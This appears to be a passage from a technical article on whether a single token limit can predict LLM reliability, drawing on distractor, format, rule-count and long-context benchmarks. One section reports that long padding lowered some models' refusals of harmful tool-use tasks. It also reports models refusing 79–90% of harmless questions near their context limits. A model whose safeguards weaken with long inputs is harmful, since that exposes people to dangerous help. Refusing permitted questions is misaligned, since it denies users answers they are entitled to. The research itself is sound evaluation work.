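| Model | 128,000 tokens, 80% hard (%) | Deletion: 32,000 tokens, 80% hard (%) | Swap: 128,000 tokens, no hard passages (%) |
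|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.5 | 23.8 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 71.7 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8 | 53.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76.2 | 80.8 | 93.2 |

Every model did better on a long prompt with no hard passages than on a prompt a quarter as long that was mostly hard passages. Swapping out the hard passages removed about 102,000 tokens of hard text, while deletion removed about 77,000. But the swap improved performance more without shortening the prompt, so the content of the hard passages must have caused much of the original loss.

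Repeated sentences are an unusually harmless replacement. Replacing text with only random Wikipedia passages instead still worked better than deleting it for Llama-3.1-8B (74.7% against 69.8%) and Qwen3-Next-80B (86.0% against 80.3%). For Qwen2.5-7B, deletion worked better on HotpotQA (42.5% against 24.5%) and TriviaQA (62.5% against 42.5%), so users of that model would benefit from deleting ordinary passages too.

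*MUDDLE* (2026) keeps the document with the answer fixed and surrounds it with either documents on the same topic that lack the answer or random documents of the same length. On OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the documents on the same topic lowered accuracy more at both prompt lengths tested. With random documents, accuracy stayed close to its level with no added documents. The effect was small and varied between models, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

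By the same reasoning, Liu advises developers to remove duplicates and resolve contradictions before trying to shorten the prompt. That order looks right for Qwen3-Next-80B. But removing only some of the hard passages often helps little, because the first ones added did most of the harm in Gao and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-Next-80B gained only 3.0 points when repeated sentences replaced three quarters of the hard text in the 128,000-token prompts, compared with 17.0 when they replaced all of it.

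## Whether one number can state when behaviour holds

Developers test a model on a limited set of prompts and then want to know which other prompts the results apply to. The most convenient answer would be a token limit, such as "below 100,000 tokens, the model behaves as tested", because a program could count the tokens in each prompt and split or reject any that are too long.

Programmers call this kind of arrangement an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption about the input with a guarantee about the output. Binary search, for example, finds an item in a list by repeatedly halving the part that may contain it. If the list is sorted, the search is guaranteed to return the item's correct position. Anyone can check the assumption by comparing each item with the next, and a programmer can prove from the code that the guarantee holds for every sorted list. For a language model,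 the guarantee has to come from tests, so it can only be statistical, for example that at least 95% of the answers are right.

### What the number has to do

Let v(x) be the number that describes a prompt x, such as its token count. Let r(x) be the model's reliability on that prompt, meaning the share of repeated runs in which it behaves as it should. The number could meet either of two standards:

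- **Equal values:** if v(x) = v(y), then r(x) = r(y).
- **Safe limit:** if v(x) ≤ N, then r(x) ≥ R, where R is the reliability the user needs.

A number fails the equal-values standard if any two prompts with the same value differ in reliability, whatever the reason.

The safe-limit standard allows reliability to vary below the limit, as long as it is high enough on even the worst prompt. To check this, a tester has to find the most harmful content that fits within N tokens. If any prompt is allowed, that content is very harmful at almost any N. For example, two sentences that give different numbers for the loaves left at Mara's bakery take up fewer than 50 tokens, and no reader could tell which is right. A short prompt can also pose a problem that the model cannot solve. A token limit can therefore meet this standard only if it comes with a description of the prompts it covers, such as questions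 that have one right answer and that the model can solve from the evidence alone.

### Prompts with the same value and different accuracy

For each of four candidate numbers, the table shows a case where the number is the same but the behaviour differs. The first three rows come from Gao and colleagues' main experiment, and the last comes from Bansal and colleagues' transaction logs.

| Number | Value in both prompts | What differs | Model | Accuracy (%) |
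|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | 128,000 | Repeated sentences or hard passages as filler | Qwen3-Next-80B | 94.8 and 78.4 |
| Amount of hard text | About 26,000 tokens | 128,000 or 32,000 tokens in total, with random passages as the other filler | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8 and 49.8 |
| Share of hard text | 80% | 128,000 or 32,000 tokens in total, with repeated sentences as the other filler | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 and 71.7 |
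| Attention on the evidence | 0.42 and 0.41 | A log of 512 or 2,536 tokens | Qwen3-4B, updated | 28.0 and 14.4 |

Token counts also depend on the model and the layout of the text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested models on invented facts about 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated the facts, so no model could know them from training, and many entries shared details such as a discoverer's name, which made them easy to confuse. The actual token count was 1.1 to 1.6 times the estimate, depending on the provider. Formatting the facts rather than using plain text added 22% to 37% to the token count.

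Recall of these facts was nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply, by an amount that depended on the format. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats. The best format for one model or length was the worst for another, so a fixed correction for format would not make a single token count reliable.

Dividing the token count by the size of the context window makes no difference for a single model, because it divides every count by the same constant. It might help when comparing different models. Eliav found that the differences between formats depended more on how close the prompt came to the model's limit than on the absolute number of tokens.

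However, models with the same window size can perform very differently when the window is nearly full. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models with windows of 1 million tokens on MRCR, the test with repeated requests. At 1 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on prompts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. A rule such as "safe up to half the window" would therefore mean something different for each model.

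### Counting distractors and measuring similarity

Accuracy can also change while the number of distractors stays the same. In Ghaffari and colleagues' fixed-length test, Claude Sonnet 4 made errors only when the 299 other records had the same format as the evidence.

A similarity measure could in principle capture such differences. Ghaffari and colleagues compared the names in the records by the proportion of three-character sequences they shared. The average was 0.010 for the same-format records and 0.317 for the records with a matching surname, so Claude did better when the names were more alike. This measure covers only the spelling of the names, not the meaning of the records.

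Embedding similarity, which compares meanings, also has problems as a single measure. In Chroma's tests, accuracy fell as prompts grew even though the similarity between question and needle stayed the same. A similarity score also cannot show whether a passage helps or harms. A copy of the evidence with one digit changed is almost as similar to the evidence as an exact copy, but it contradicts the right answer instead of supporting it.

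The effective distractor count is supposed to include only the passages that really compete with the evidence, but it has no settled definition. Ghaffari and colleagues call a distractor aliased when its attention score s_i is close to the evidence's score s_r:

|s_i − s_r| ≤ ε

Read literally, this wording leaves out any distractor that outscores the evidence by more than ε, although such a distractor would do the most harm. Their definition of the count is looser and sets no cut-off. In a system with a search filter, they count the passages the filter keeps. If a filter kept 192 paragraphs and only three of them competed, the count for the same prompt could be 192 or 3.

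Even a precise version would fail the equal-values standard for attention. Suppose ε is 2 and the evidence and each distractor are single tokens. Three distractors give a count of three whether they score the same as the evidence or 2 lower, but the evidence gets 25% of the attention in the first case and 71% in the second.

### Attention as a condition

Attention mass on the evidence gives more weight to stronger competitors, so it avoids this problem. Liu found that it predicted losses much better than length did. But it still left at least 42% of the variation in losses unexplained in each of the five models.

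A limit on attention would also have to differ between models, because Liu found different thresholds for different models. The damage below the threshold varied too. According to Liu's fitted slopes, halving the attention reduces the right answer's probability to 38% of its previous value on Qwen2.5-0.5B and to 6% on OLMo-2-1B. All these results come from one task, copying a four-digit code, and from models with at most 3 billion parameters. A threshold for that task may not apply to a question that requires several facts or a long calculation.

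Attention mass can help explain errors on test prompts, but it is a poor condition for deciding which new prompts to accept. Users of commercial models generally cannot see attention scores. Developers can measure them by running the prompt through the model once, but they also need to know where the evidence is. In Liu's test, the experimenter knew because they had placed it. In an ordinary prompt, the model has to find the evidence, and a user who already knew where it was could send the evidence alone.

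### Effective context length

Another approach is to assign a number to the model instead of the prompt. *RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024) defines a model's effective context length as the longest tested length at which its average score stays above a fixed threshold, which is Llama2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens. This length is a useful correction to the advertised context window, but it depends on the tasks and the threshold.

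OpenAI published the table's MRCR scores in September 2026. The GraphWalks scores are from a system card that Anthropic published in June 2026, as quoted by the website Agentpedia. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of the correct points in a network that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Model and test | Score at shorter length | Score at longer length |
|---|---|---|
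| GPT-6 Astra, MRCR | 100.0 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MRCR | 91.5 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5, GraphWalks, points within some steps | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GraphWalks, points within some steps | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5, GraphWalks, direct parents | – | 97.5 (1 million) |

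GPT-5.6 Sol has an effective length of about 512,000 tokens on MRCR with a threshold of 90, and about 1 million with a threshold of 70. Effective length also depends on the task. At 1 million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scores well above a threshold of 85 when it has to name the points that link directly to a given point, but below it when it has to follow links over several steps.

This version of MRCR has eight needles at every length, so a longer conversation does not contain more needles that a model could confuse with the right reply. GPT-5.6 Sol's loss of 17.7 points must therefore have another cause, such as the length or the other turns in the conversation. The newer GPT-6 Astra lost only 3.7 points, so a length limit based on GPT-5.6 Sol would be far too strict for it, at least on this task.

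OpenAI's and Anthropic's autumn models are hard to compare by input length. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include no GraphWalks scores and no MRCR scores for Claude models. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes only ProgramBench under long context. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across effort settings, so users who choose a lower setting may get worse results at the same length.

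### Refusals in long prompts

A limit that works for accuracy may not work for other behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models simulated tool-use tasks, some harmful and some harmless, and measured how often the models refused the harmful ones as random padding grew.

The models did not change in the same direction:

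- **GPT-4.1-nano** refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. With 800,000 tokens, the rate was lower again.
- **Grok 4 Fast** refused about 80% without padding and fewer as the padding grew. The paper's abstract puts the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, but its main text describes it as half the original rate.
- **DeepSeek-V3.1** refused slightly less often with moderate padding, then more often near its limit of 128,000 tokens.
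- **GPT-5** had a very high refusal rate at every length tested.

These rates do not directly measure how well safeguards work. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks also fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so fewer refusals did not mean that it carried out more harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Filters run by the companies that host the models may also have affected the results.

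The type of padding also mattered, but Hadeliya and colleagues compared types by how much of the harmful tasks the models completed, not by refusal rate. GPT-4.1-nano completed the least when the padding consisted of other task descriptions and more when it was ordinary prose of the same length, so a token count would not predict its behaviour here either.

*LongSafety* (2025) shortened the documents in 200 prompts to various lengths and measured how often the models' responses were safe. The rate fell steadily with length for Llama 3.1 models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it dropped sharply when the prompt included even a short document, then hardly changed as the document got longer. A length limit would make some sense for Llama 3.1, but it would do little for GPT-4o unless it excluded almost every document.

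The shortened versions kept the paragraphs most closely related to the safety topic. This made it less likely that shortening removed important content, but it also meant that the longer versions had a larger share of less relevant text, so both length and relevance differed between versions.

Models can also decline harmless questions. In Eliav's test, models rarely or never refused to answer in short prompts, but their refusal rates reached 79% to 90% near their context limits. They never invented an answer to the 5,760 questions about facts not in the text, and they accepted a false premise in at most 8.3% of cases. Counting only invented answers would have shown no problem at any length.

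Content may matter more than length for a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user. Eliav cites 80,433 trials by Prasad (2026), in which length had a reliable effect only in models below roughly 20 to 24 billion active parameters. A substantially larger effect came from whether the earlier conversation leaned towards agreement or correction.

### Following instructions

Instruction-following appears to decline more consistently. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two benchmarks, LIFBench and LongGenBench, in which models followed instructions less well as prompts grew longer and the instructions more complex. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, and found that they missed explicit constraints more often as their context grew. One agent was told to add results to a file without changing its column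 names, but it never looked at the existing file and used different names.

A short prompt can also contain more instructions than a model can follow. In another experiment, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits, required words and a set number of paragraphs. With 80 rules, none of the 160 responses from any model followed them all. Eighty short rules probably take up no more than a few thousand tokens.

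A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in 1.7% of its responses, so this result does not mean that the models ignored most of the rules. A user who needs every rule followed still has to limit the number of rules, which a token limit would not do. Eliav did not add padding to these prompts, so the experiment does not show how the number of rules and prompt length combine.

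### When a token limit is useful

A token limit still has practical advantages. Anyone can easily count tokens before sending a prompt, without access to the model's internals. For a fixed kind of input, the limit can also be a good statistical rule, which requires only that average reliability below the limit be high enough, not that every prompt succeed.

Suppose a property company always asks a model for the rent in an English lease. Longer leases probably contain more clauses about money, and if the number of those clauses rises fairly steadily with length, the token count is a partial proxy for the number of distractors. Gao and colleagues' proportional reductions suggest that such a proxy can work. A user could have predicted accuracy fairly well from length alone, but only while hard passages made up between 20% and 80% of the text. Eliav's recall results also support using a single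 number, since a limit of about 64,000 tokens would have kept accuracy near its maximum in every format.

The company could set its limit with a fairly small test. If the true reliability were 99%, the chance of 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A run of 300 right answers is therefore good evidence that reliability is at least 99%, and a run of 59 is enough for 95%. The test leases have to be a random sample of the leases the company will use, with enough of them close to the limit.

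Scoring errors can make such a test unreliable. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to mark answers and checked 400 of its decisions by hand. In 17 of them (4.25%), it had marked a correct answer wrong. With that error rate, even a model that answered every question correctly would appear to miss a 99% standard.

The limit also stops being valid when the inputs change. If the company starts including old versions of each lease, the prompts may stay below the limit but contain several different rents. A change of model, format or instructions could also make the old test results misleading.

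### A condition with several variables

A more dependable condition would describe the content of the prompt as well as its length. Ghaffari and colleagues recommend that tests vary six things independently: length, effective distractor count, the position of the evidence, the number of pieces of evidence, the similarity of the distractors, and the range of token positions. The results on formats and rules suggest adding both of those. For the property company, the condition might look like this (the limits are invented):

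| Condition | How to check it before sending the prompt |
|---|---|
| At most 64,000 tokens | Exact count with the model's own tokenizer |
| English leases in plain text | File check and language detector |
| At most 20 rules in the instructions | Simple count |
| At most five other passages about rent | Search program, with some errors |
| No two passages give different current rents | A person or another model, with some errors |
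| The answer is in one passage | Hard to check without answering the question |

The guarantee could then be that at least 95% of answers are right for leases that meet all six conditions. Refusals and instruction-following would need their own tests and limits. The last two conditions are the hardest to check, so the guarantee would depend partly on how reliable those checks are.

Each extra variable also multiplies the number of combinations to test. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra of $10 per million input tokens, 300 prompts at each of five lengths (8,000, 32,000, 128,000, 512,000 and 1 million tokens) would cost about $5,000. Testing four kinds of filler, three numbers of distractors and three positions of the evidence at each length would take 54,000 prompts and cost about $181,000. Neither figure includes the model's answers, which cost $50 per million tokens. Reusing stored input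 could make the test cheaper.

Researchers usually test far less. Eliav made 960 calls per model in the experiment on rules, but only 20 for each combination of rule count, format and placement. Even 20 successes in a row would be good evidence only that a model is at least about 86% reliable. Hadeliya and colleagues used the simplest set of tasks to save money, and cost was one reason they stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens of padding.

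Changing one variable at a time from a standard prompt would save money by reducing the 180 combinations in the example to 12. But it would miss cases where two variables together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than twice as much accuracy to hard text in a long prompt as to a similar amount of hard text in a short one.

Another way is to test only the combination that looks worst, such as the longest prompt with the most distractors, and assume that easier prompts are safe. Testing 300 prompts of 1 million tokens each would cost about $3,000. But the assumption can fail. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often with 200,000 tokens of padding than with 800,000, so testing only the longest prompts would have missed the higher refusal rate.
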